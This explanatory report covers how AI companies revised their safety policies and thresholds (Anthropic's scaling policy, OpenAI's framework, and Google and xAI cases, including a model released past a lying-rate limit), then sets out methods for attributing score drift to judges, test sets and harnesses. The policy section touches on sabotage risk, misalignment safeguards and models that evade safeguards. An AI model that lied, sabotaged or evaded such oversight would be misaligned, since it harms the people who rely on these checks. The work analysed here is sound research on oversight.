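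Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed both the reasoning and the description of the change as minor. The new exclusion covered any employee with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic had not said how many employees that was, and it could have been a large share of the technical staff. Outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that excludes those employees may also be weaker against outsiders. A model good enough to do a junior researcher's job would be worth stealing for reasons unrelated to weapons.

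Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic did not meet the old security standard when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, since it would otherwise have had little reason to change the standard that week, but acknowledged other explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, later said that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it required protection against technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available, and others had always assumed a less demanding standard. For the second group, the new footnote was a clarification, but it removed a protection for anyone relying on the published wording.

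### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under this commitment, a model either had or had not crossed a threshold, and crossing it triggered a specified response.

Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its safety policy on 24 February. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They would require developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, instead of matching a capability to a fixed list of controls.

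Anthropic's stated reason was a collective-action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, because the first requires a clear lead and the second requires every leading rival to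 be able to make that argument.

The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and has significant redactions.

### One threshold, reworded three times in 2026

Version 2.1 contained two thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The current policy has no separate threshold for entry-level work. It keeps a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which a company also meets if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

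Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy defined acceleration as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling how much researchers get done. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant the rate at which AI improves. Anthropic said on its website that the change did not significantly alter the policy, while the changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to match the original intent.

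The two readings are far apart. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour.
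3. Labour must therefore increase by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.

On these assumptions, a company could double its researchers' output and still be well short of the threshold. Anthropic had already reported in a system card that staff who used Claude heavily estimated a median speed-up of about twofold. Such estimates may be inflated, but if the threshold referred to productivity, they would have put the company close to it.

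Under the July revision, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much. Suppose progress would now run at 1 unit a year without AI, the fastest earlier rate was 1.5, and the actual rate is 2.4. The actual rate is more than twice the rate without AI but only 1.6 times the fastest earlier rate, so the threshold is not met.

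Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue as before. This reason is coherent, and Anthropic admitted that the idea had been hard to define in measurable terms. The revision still made the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect on 8 July, a week before the assessment date for the models in the company's next risk report.

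### When the tests stopped helping

The evidence used to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold can change while the threshold's wording stays the same. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling out that it had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by tightening its reporting requirements. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

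Part of the subjective evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and that it relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including the survey.

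Replacing a test with a survey is a drastic change of judge. A program that checks whether code runs gives the same result regardless of the consequences for the company, but employees know what their answers will mean for a release. There is also no obvious set of old answers that could show whether the survey is more lenient than the test. Anthropic had few good alternatives. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second report, its best task-based tests had saturated by that summer. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

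By then the main evidence was the speed of progress. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of its figures. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so the verdict depended on how Anthropic chose to describe a borderline result.

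METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from its published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. Progress was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

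On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing for its planned share sale. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed, and Anthropic based the declaration in the filing on its expectations about future models.

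Acting on a forecast is stricter than waiting for proof, especially when benchmark trends reveal a speed-up only after the research that caused it. But the consequences of crossing the threshold also changed. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required safeguards beyond ASL-3 at the higher AI research threshold and ruled out training or deploying a model without the required safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, meeting the threshold does not require a pause, but it commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and reports open to outside review. The comparison is inexact because the two policies define the threshold differently.

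### OpenAI's release conditions

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported three changes to what a release had to satisfy:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk allowed at release | Medium | High, with appropriate safeguards, and possibly critical if a rival had released a similar model |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Assessed before release | Handled through terms of service and monitoring |
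| Fine-tuned versions of a model | Safety tests required | No longer required, according to the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler |

The change in the first row is smaller than it looks. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if its protections reduced the risk to medium. The new framework put more weight on whether the safeguards were sufficient and less on a final risk grade. It also became tighter in some areas, with clearer risk categories and more attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, and some experts welcomed these changes.

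OpenAI loosened its thresholds more clearly when it removed persuasion, because a model could no longer fail on persuasion before release. OpenAI announced the change publicly. One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before people use a model. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

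Other critics objected to OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes the threshold depend on competitors' releases, which OpenAI doesn't control. If two companies have such a clause, each can lower its requirements in response to the other, just as a series of releases can decline when the team compares each version only with the last. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Doing both would limit the decline.

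A clause in Anthropic's policy works in the opposite direction. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the protection, but will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

### The same words, read differently

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public tracker called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Several of its cases involve no change of wording, and Gallagher describes these for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

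In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's safety framework as requiring models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the framework was not ambiguous.

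OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Under its reading, the safeguards depended on a condition nobody could reliably test for, so they might never apply. A later revision that stated the condition explicitly would look like a clarification, even though the standard had already changed when the model was released.

Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. It later said it had also run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher takes this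 as a sign that users had already been using the new model.

xAI, the developer of Grok, published a rule with a number in it. Under the framework it issued in August 2025, it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model. If that is right, xAI created an exception for the first release that needed one. Gallagher objects that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk when a model acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

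Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, one point under the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) A margin that small could be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that truly lied 51% of the time would score 49% or lower in about one run out of ten. The limit is also lenient, despite being clear, because a model could lie in almost half its answers and still pass.

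### Were the revisions justified?

Critics say the February 2026 rewrite broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Gallagher notes that researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because their investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost.

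Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it on its merits. The old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though Karnofsky accepts that the company had let people think the policy was more binding than it was. The old policy's next safety level would probably have required security against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models might need that level of security within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time without something close to a pause.

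Karnofsky also doubts that a tripwire suits the kind of evidence companies can gather. Nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, the company could not show that the risk from its models was low, and it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after running a randomised trial. If the range of uncertainty is wide, a company that pauses on reaching it may stop for years without persuading anyone else that there is a danger.

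Both sides agree that the earlier policy put pressure on Anthropic to find that its models fell short of the thresholds. Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" in a passage quoted by Gallagher, though he does not believe that it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His is an unusually direct description of how a threshold can distort the judgement about whether a model has reached it.

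Karnofsky wants to make it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, so that people can assess it more honestly. The November 2026 declaration fits that view, since Anthropic reported crossing a major threshold based on a forecast when it could have waited. But it is only one case, and the declaration was easier to make partly because it no longer required a pause. Gallagher instead wants to keep the standards strict and have someone else write and apply them, as an independent board writes the accounting rules for American companies. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set good standards that last. His argument counts against detailed legislation, but it doesn't show that a company should judge its own models.

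The timing of some changes supports the critics. The insider exclusion came eight days before Anthropic needed the standard, and xAI's exemption for coding models came with a release that had failed. The timing of the February 2026 rewrite supports them less. Anthropic had already judged that Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold and had published a sabotage report anyway, so that release did not depend on the rewrite.

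Across Anthropic's eight revisions, most changes to thresholds and required safeguards loosened them, with the AI research threshold of 2024 as the main exception. Most changes to reporting and outside review made them stricter, though under version 3.4 Anthropic has to share the full risk report with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff. On balance, outsiders now get more information about Anthropic's risks but fewer promises about how it will respond.

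The Watchtower cases cannot be used to make a similar count for the industry, because the tracker focuses on weakened and broken commitments. It would be unlikely to include a model that a company quietly held back for failing a threshold.

### What the published texts leave out

A changelog gives the date of a policy change and the company's stated reason for it. It doesn't show when the discussion began, what test results people had seen or which alternatives they rejected. Anthropic could settle Greenblatt's question about May 2025 by publishing dated records of when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and what its security could withstand on that day.

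Outside reviewers can see more, but they can't always share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk but omits most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its declaration five days later.

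Control over publication matters even when a company doesn't use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed the terms in the review, which a veto would have kept from being published.

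A policy's wording also cannot show whether the safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed the gap.

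## When a result moves, how can one tell which part moved it?

A team can measure how much one part of a programme affects a score by changing only that part. If the same answers score 0.80 with last year's judge and 0.83 with this year's, the judge accounts for the difference, apart from noise. If several parts have changed since the last release, comparing the scores before and after can't separate their effects, so the team has to go back and score the combinations of old and new parts that it skipped.

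NAEP, the US school test, had this problem in the 1980s. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen so sharply since 1984 that officials delayed the 1986 results by at least four months. NAEP had also changed the test's design between those years. To find out whether the new design had caused the drop, it gave students both the 1984 and the 1986 versions in 1988. If similar students did worse on the 1986 version, the design was the cause.

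*‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that the new design probably caused most of the drop in NAEP's 1986 reading scores. Reading ability had dipped only slightly by 1986 and had recovered by 1988. NAEP had reused questions from 1984, but Zwick (1992) also attributes part of the drop to changes in their order and context. An AI programme could make the same mistake by freezing its questions and then changing the harness that presents them.

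NAEP's analysts concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." A long-lived AI evaluation programme can't always follow this advice, because test sets age and vendors withdraw the models used as judges. It can still measure the effect of each change it makes.

### Crossed re-scoring

Suppose a team has replaced both its test set and its judge since it approved its reference release. The release scored 0.80 at the time and scores 0.90 now. The system is the same, so the whole rise of 0.10 comes from the programme. To divide it between the set and the judge, the team scores the release under all four combinations:

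| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old test set | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| New test set | 0.84 | 0.90 |

This requires only one new run of the release. The team has stored the release's answers to the old set, so the new judge can score those. The team then runs the release on the new set, and both judges score the answers.

The new set adds 0.04 with the old judge but 0.07 with the new one. The new judge adds 0.03 on the old set but 0.06 on the new one. The size of each effect therefore depends on which part the team changes first. Averaging over the two orders gives:

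Set: ½ × [(0.84 − 0.80) + (0.90 − 0.83)] = 0.055

Judge: ½ × [(0.83 − 0.80) + (0.90 − 0.84)] = 0.045

The two add up to 0.10, as they should.

If the effects were independent, the release would have scored 0.80 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.87 with both parts new. The remaining 0.03 is an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when both parts change. For example, the new set might require longer answers, and the new judge might give long answers especially high scores. Averaging assigns half of the interaction to each part, which is a reasonable convention, but the four scores contain more information than the two averages.

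Changes to the judge and the test set are likely to interact whenever a new judge shifts the scores of good and bad answers differently, as Zhang and Yang found with Gemma. Switching to the new version of Gemma would lower the average score on a test set full of weak proposals and raise it on a set full of strong ones.

The team can also use the table to assess its next release. If that release scores 0.92 with the new set and judge, only 0.02 of the rise from 0.80 comes from a better system, because the reference release already scores 0.90 under the same conditions.

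With 500 items in each set, some of these effects could be due to chance. The two sets contain different items, so if each item is scored pass or fail, the set's effect of 0.04 under the old judge has a standard error of about 0.024. The judge's effect can be estimated more precisely because both judges score the same answers. If they disagree on 7% of the old answers, the judge's effect of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.012. The interaction is harder to establish because it compares the judge's effect across two separate sets of items.

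### More parts and missing combinations

The same method works for any number of parts. The team lists every order in which it could have changed them, notes how much the score moves when each part changes, and averages each part's movements over all the orders. This average is the part's *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory used to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses it to explain why a machine-learning model performs worse in a new setting.

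Researchers often have to estimate results for combinations of old and new conditions that they can't observe. For example, a hospital can't observe this year's patients under last year's conditions, so Zhang and colleagues reweight the available data to estimate what would have happened. Researchers also have to assume which variables influence which, because very different changes in the data can raise a model's error by exactly the same amount. An evaluation team needs fewer assumptions because it can usually swap the judge or the test set and see how the result changes.

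Adding the harness as a third part raises the number of combinations from four to eight. The harness affects the answers, so the team needs new runs of the system as well as new scores. METR's comparison of two harnesses on old and new tasks was a partial version of this design. A fourth part raises the number to 16, which is a good reason not to change everything at once.

Sometimes a team can no longer run every combination. If the vendor has withdrawn the old judge, the team can't produce the table's 0.84, but it has the recorded 0.80 and can still produce the 0.83 and the 0.90. It can attribute 0.03 to the judge and 0.07 to the set, but it can't tell how much of the 0.07 is interaction between the two. If the old release is gone, only the 0.80 and the 0.83 are available.

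### Applying the old and new thresholds

A threshold affects the verdict but never the score. Suppose the team has also lowered its threshold from 0.85 to 0.82. It can apply both thresholds to the four scores without running or judging anything again:

| Test set and judge | Score | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 0.80 | fails | fails |
| New set, old judge | 0.84 | fails | passes |
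| Old set, new judge | 0.83 | fails | passes |
| Both new | 0.90 | passes | passes |

The release failed under the old programme and passes under the new one. Any two of the three changes would have been enough to turn the fail into a pass, but no single change would have been.

Rules about which results count are different because they do change the reported score. If the team stops counting timeouts as failures, it can switch between the old and new rules, as it does with the judge.

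### Re-scoring a small fixed sample

Full crossed re-scoring makes sense when a team is replacing something important, but a small sample may be enough for routine checks on a judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, with every available judge scoring the same essays. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider.

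All five version changes shifted the average score by more than chance would explain. The largest was 133 points, on the 1,000-point scale used for the Portuguese essays. If a school had changed judges between two years, its results could have fallen by that much even though its students wrote equally well. Calibrating the judges against human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points.

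For four of the five shifts, re-scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions gave at least an 86% chance of detection. Detecting the smallest shift required about 100 essays.

Correlation with human scores would have been a poor substitute for this check. All the judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 on the Portuguese essays, yet their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Taking 100 points off every essay would leave a judge's correlation unchanged but fail many more students. In the worst case that Sunkavalli tested, calibration reduced the share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. It did not remove the judges' disagreements about individual essays.

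Sunkavalli reached every judge through a single cloud platform, so each change of version may also have included a change in how the platform ran the model. The experiment shows a change in the judge as customers receive it, which is what matters for the score, but it doesn't show whether the model or the platform caused that change.

One judge also became unavailable partway through the study, when its provider restricted access to older models, so it graded only the Portuguese essays.

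### Monitoring the judge and the system together

A company that scores live conversations may want to know about a change within days rather than at the next release. Li designed two monitors for this, one that tracks the system's scores and another that tracks the judge.

The judge's monitor uses an anchor set of answers with fixed human scores, 200 of them in the main experiments. After every fifth new answer, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

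To decide when the gap has changed enough, Li uses a *betting process*. It works like this:

1. Rescale each gap to lie between 0 and 1, using g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2. Record the average gap at the start, g₀.
2. Begin with an imaginary stake of 1, and bet that the judge has become stricter.
3. Each time the judge re-scores an anchor, multiply the stake by 1 + λ(g₀ − g). Here λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must choose before it sees the score.
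4. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches a fixed limit, such as 100.

If the judge has not changed, the bet is fair, so the expected value of the stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the stake ever reaching 100 is then at most 1 in 100, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often anyone checks it. On the first dataset, Li runs ten bets at once, one for stricter and one for more lenient scoring on each of five qualities. The chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is therefore at most 10%.

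If the judge has become stricter, the stake starts to grow. Suppose the judge's scores used to match the human scores on average (g₀ = 0.50) and have since fallen by 0.10 (g = 0.45). With λ set to 1, the stake grows by 5% per anchor and reaches 100 after 95 anchors. With λ set to 2, it grows by 10% per anchor and reaches 100 after 49. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the growth.

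The second monitor places similar bets on new answers to detect declines. A cheap judge scores every answer, and the main judge scores a sample, usually 30%, to correct the cheap judge's errors. Each combination of topic and quality has its own bet because the overall average can hide a decline in one topic. In one test with a mild decline confined to one topic, separate bets detected it in 73% of runs, while a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it using the same 30% sample.

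A stricter judge can set off both monitors, since it lowers the scores of new answers too. Li therefore makes the system's monitor wait before it blames the system:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that nothing has drifted.
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the system's monitor, or within a set number of answers after it, the verdict is that the judge changed.
- If the system's monitor raises an alarm and the waiting window ends without one from the anchors, the verdict is that the system changed.

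### What the experiments found

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). Li ran each condition 60 times, each time on a stream of 1,200 items in which something changed after the first 300. The main judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the main judge partway through the stream and scored slightly more leniently, by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR. A separate comparison that excluded alarms raised before the change gives a detection rate of 97% on HelpSteer2, so two of the 60 detections were probably false alarms raised before the change.

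The median delay was about 500 answers on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. A busy chatbot might produce that many in an hour. A team that scores 100 answers a month would wait about five months, so it would do better to re-score the whole anchor set before each release.

This test shows that the anchors can detect a small change, but it is a weak test of attribution. A more lenient judge raises scores, and the system's monitor reacts only to declines, so there was little risk of blaming the system for the change in the judge.

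The second test was harder. Li kept the same model as judge but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered scores enough to set off the system's monitor. In half of the 120 runs only the judge changed, and in the other half the system also got worse. The table shows how many of the 120 verdicts wrongly blamed the system:

| Waiting window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
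|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 29 | 5 |
| 150 answers | 18 | 1 |
| 300 answers | 10 | 0 |

With the longest window, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. The new prompt had a larger effect on the summaries, so the anchors reacted sooner. Using a longer window delayed the method's conclusion but did not make the monitors miss more real declines.

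When both the judge and the system had changed, Li counted "judge" as the correct verdict, reasoning that scores from a changed judge can't show anything reliable about the system. In 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on HelpSteer2, the system had also got worse, which the verdict did not show. A team that took the verdict as evidence that the system had not got worse would have kept a worse product.

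The rolling z-test described earlier raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the unchanged TL;DR streams. The betting process raised them on only 3% of each. The Page-Hinkley test, another standard method, also raised few false alarms after calibration on 60 streams without drift, but it caught the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs.

The 60 runs provide less evidence than 60 independent runs would, because they all draw on the same stored scores for about 1,500 items per dataset and include only two real changes of judge, both involving Google models. The results show that the method works reliably on those two changes, but not how often it would catch the changes vendors actually make.

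### Why too few anchors are dangerous

A weak anchor set can be worse than a blind spot, because it can lead the team to blame the wrong part. Li demonstrated this by lowering the judge's scores artificially by 0.25, with some added noise, and using a short waiting window of 50 answers. The table shows the verdicts on HelpSteer2, out of 60 runs for each row:

| What really changed | 200 anchors, one after every 5 answers | 50 anchors, one after every 20 answers |
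|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 nothing, 2 judge | 60 nothing |
| System | 41 system, 17 nothing, 2 judge | 40 system, 20 nothing |
| Judge | 60 judge | 48 system, 12 judge |
| Both | 60 judge | 50 system, 10 judge |

With the smaller anchor set, 48 of the 60 judge changes looked like a decline in the system, and the team could have withdrawn a good product in each case.

The smaller anchor set failed mainly because it was slow. Its median delay was 420 answers, or about 21 re-scored anchors, compared with 120 answers, or about 24 anchors, for the larger set. The monitor needed roughly the same number of re-scored anchors in both cases, but the smaller set supplied only one after every 20 answers. Re-scoring the anchors more often would probably help more than collecting new ones.

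Improving the system's monitor can also make attribution worse. When the main judge scored more of the new answers, the monitor reacted sooner to the judge's stricter scores. With anchors after every fifth answer and a window of 50, raising the share of answers the main judge sampled from 10% to 30% increased the share of judge changes wrongly attributed to the system from 7% to 33%. A team that scores more new answers therefore has to score more anchors too, or wait longer before attributing a change.

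The full arrangement costs about 64% as much as having the main judge score every answer. That estimate includes the judges' fees but not pay for the people who score the anchors. A version costing 21% as much missed most real declines.

### What the monitors can't distinguish

The human scores on the anchors can become outdated. Suppose a company decides that its assistant should no longer give detailed medical advice, and rewrites the judge's prompt to match. The new judge's scores will differ from the old human scores, so comparing them will raise an alarm, although the judge has changed for the better. If the company forgets to update the judge, the comparison will raise no alarm, even though the judge and the human scores both follow the old policy. Li recommends having people re-score the anchors periodically.

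The anchor monitor also pools all topics, so a judge that becomes stricter only on code will move the average gap very little. The monitor may take a long time to detect the change.

The system's monitor flags only declines, so a more lenient judge can hide one. If the system gets worse by 0.06 while the judge becomes more lenient by 0.06, the scores stay level. The anchors may reveal that the judge has changed, but the system's decline goes undetected.

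The most serious limit is that Li counts any change in new items as a change in the system, including a change in what people ask. Separate bets for each topic prevent false alarms when one topic becomes more common, but not when the questions within a topic get harder. If people who used to ask a coding assistant for short scripts start asking it to repair large programs, its coding scores will fall and the verdict will be "system", even though the assistant is as good as before.

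A programme therefore also needs a monitor for its inputs, using measures such as the embedding comparisons described earlier. It needs a record of threshold changes too, because neither monitor can detect them.

### From an alarm to a cause

Monitors can tell a team when to investigate, and crossed re-scoring can then find the cause. Suppose an assistant's average score on coding questions has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70 since the spring. The team can work through the possible causes in order:

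1. *Judge.* Have today's judge re-score the stored answers from the spring. If they now score 0.78, the judge accounts for 0.02 of the fall and 0.08 remains.
2. *Inputs.* Run the spring release on a sample of today's questions, with today's judge and the original harness. If it scores 0.73, today's questions are harder, which accounts for another 0.05.
3. *Harness.* Run the spring release on the same questions with today's harness. If it still scores 0.73, the harness made no difference.
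4. *System.* The current release scores 0.70 under exactly the same conditions, so the last 0.03 comes from the system.
5. *Threshold.* Apply the spring's decision rule and today's to both releases, and see which verdicts change.

This follows only one order of changes, so any interaction between parts is counted under whichever part changes later. It still shows that the system accounts for less than a third of the fall, and that most of the fall would remain if the team went back to the old release.

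### What to store for later

Each of these steps depends on something that the team saved in the spring. An average score alone would allow none of them.

| What to store | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their dates, categories and reference answers | Running another release on the same items |
| The full outputs of every release | Scoring old answers with a new judge |
| The judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and its score for each answer | Repeating the old scoring, and finding which answers the two judges disagree on |
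| The harness version and its settings | Running the old system in the way it originally ran |
| The decision rule, including which runs and failures count | Applying the old rule to new results |

Changing the judge's prompt can move scores by itself, and this is easy to overlook. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Yuchen Zhu's paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports a test in which ChatGPT scored the same eight stored Gemini answers with three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. ChatGPT marked all eight answers as breaking the required format when it used the first version, and none when it used the other two.

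Eight answers are too few to show how large such effects usually are, and this may be an extreme case, but it shows that an edit to the judge's prompt can affect scores more than any plausible change in the system. The instructions to the systems under test also mattered. When they made the required format less explicit, the average score across 48 answers fell from 7.69 to 2.75. Without the stored answers and both sets of prompts, a team seeing such a drop could not tell whether the answers had become worse or the judge had become stricter.

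Zhu recommends keeping an evaluation's prompts, raw answers, judge scores and summary tables separate. Each stage uses the one before it without overwriting it, so if someone finds a mistake in the scoring, they can score the original answers again. Zhu also advises against averaging results from different versions of a judge.

*JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for comparing models with language-model judges, keeps a detailed record of each run. It saves the start and end times, the code version, the exact command, every setting (including defaults) and the software environment. It also saves a *hash* of each judge prompt, a short code that changes if even one character of the prompt does. Comparing hashes is a quick way to check whether two runs used the same prompt, but nobody can recover a lost prompt from its hash, so the team has to keep the text too.

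If a judge runs under a general name, the record also has to show which version that name referred to. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) used two models under general names and recorded the version behind each. In July 2026, for example, "gemini-flash-latest" meant Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study also saved every model response, filed by judge and prompt, so that others can reproduce its results without paying for new calls. A monitoring programme that saves responses this way still needs to score its anchors afresh every time. Otherwise, if the model behind a general name changes, the software may keep returning the old judge's saved scores and hide the change.

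Publishing the judge's version with every score also helps readers. *ROSE* (2026), a method for judging whether a model has turned a question into the right database query, labels each score with the judge's model and release month. When the default judge changes, old scores keep their old labels. The label does not include the judge's prompt, so two scores with the same label could come from judges given different instructions.

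Some records are enough to detect a change but not to find its cause. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, adds an entry to a history file after every run, with the judge's identity, average and median scores, the share of results that triggered an alert, and the number of results scored. It then compares each run with earlier ones. This takes few resources and can show when scores moved. But a team can't re-score averages, so it would also need the individual results to find the cause.

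Programmes also need a record of human judgement. NCES keeps a scoring history for each NAEP question. Staff note any changes to the scoring instructions in it and review it before anyone scores that question again. An AI programme's history could include difficult answers and how graders decided to treat them, which a written rubric often leaves out.

*Position*, a 2026 paper addressed to the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a smaller package for research that depends on models running on a vendor's computers. It would contain a few test inputs with predictable results, details of the models used, and a script that reruns the tests. Later readers can use such a script to detect that a model no longer behaves as it did, but they can't use it to recover the old model. The stored answers may therefore be the only evidence left of how the old model performed.

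## How often should each part be revalidated, and what do existing rules require?

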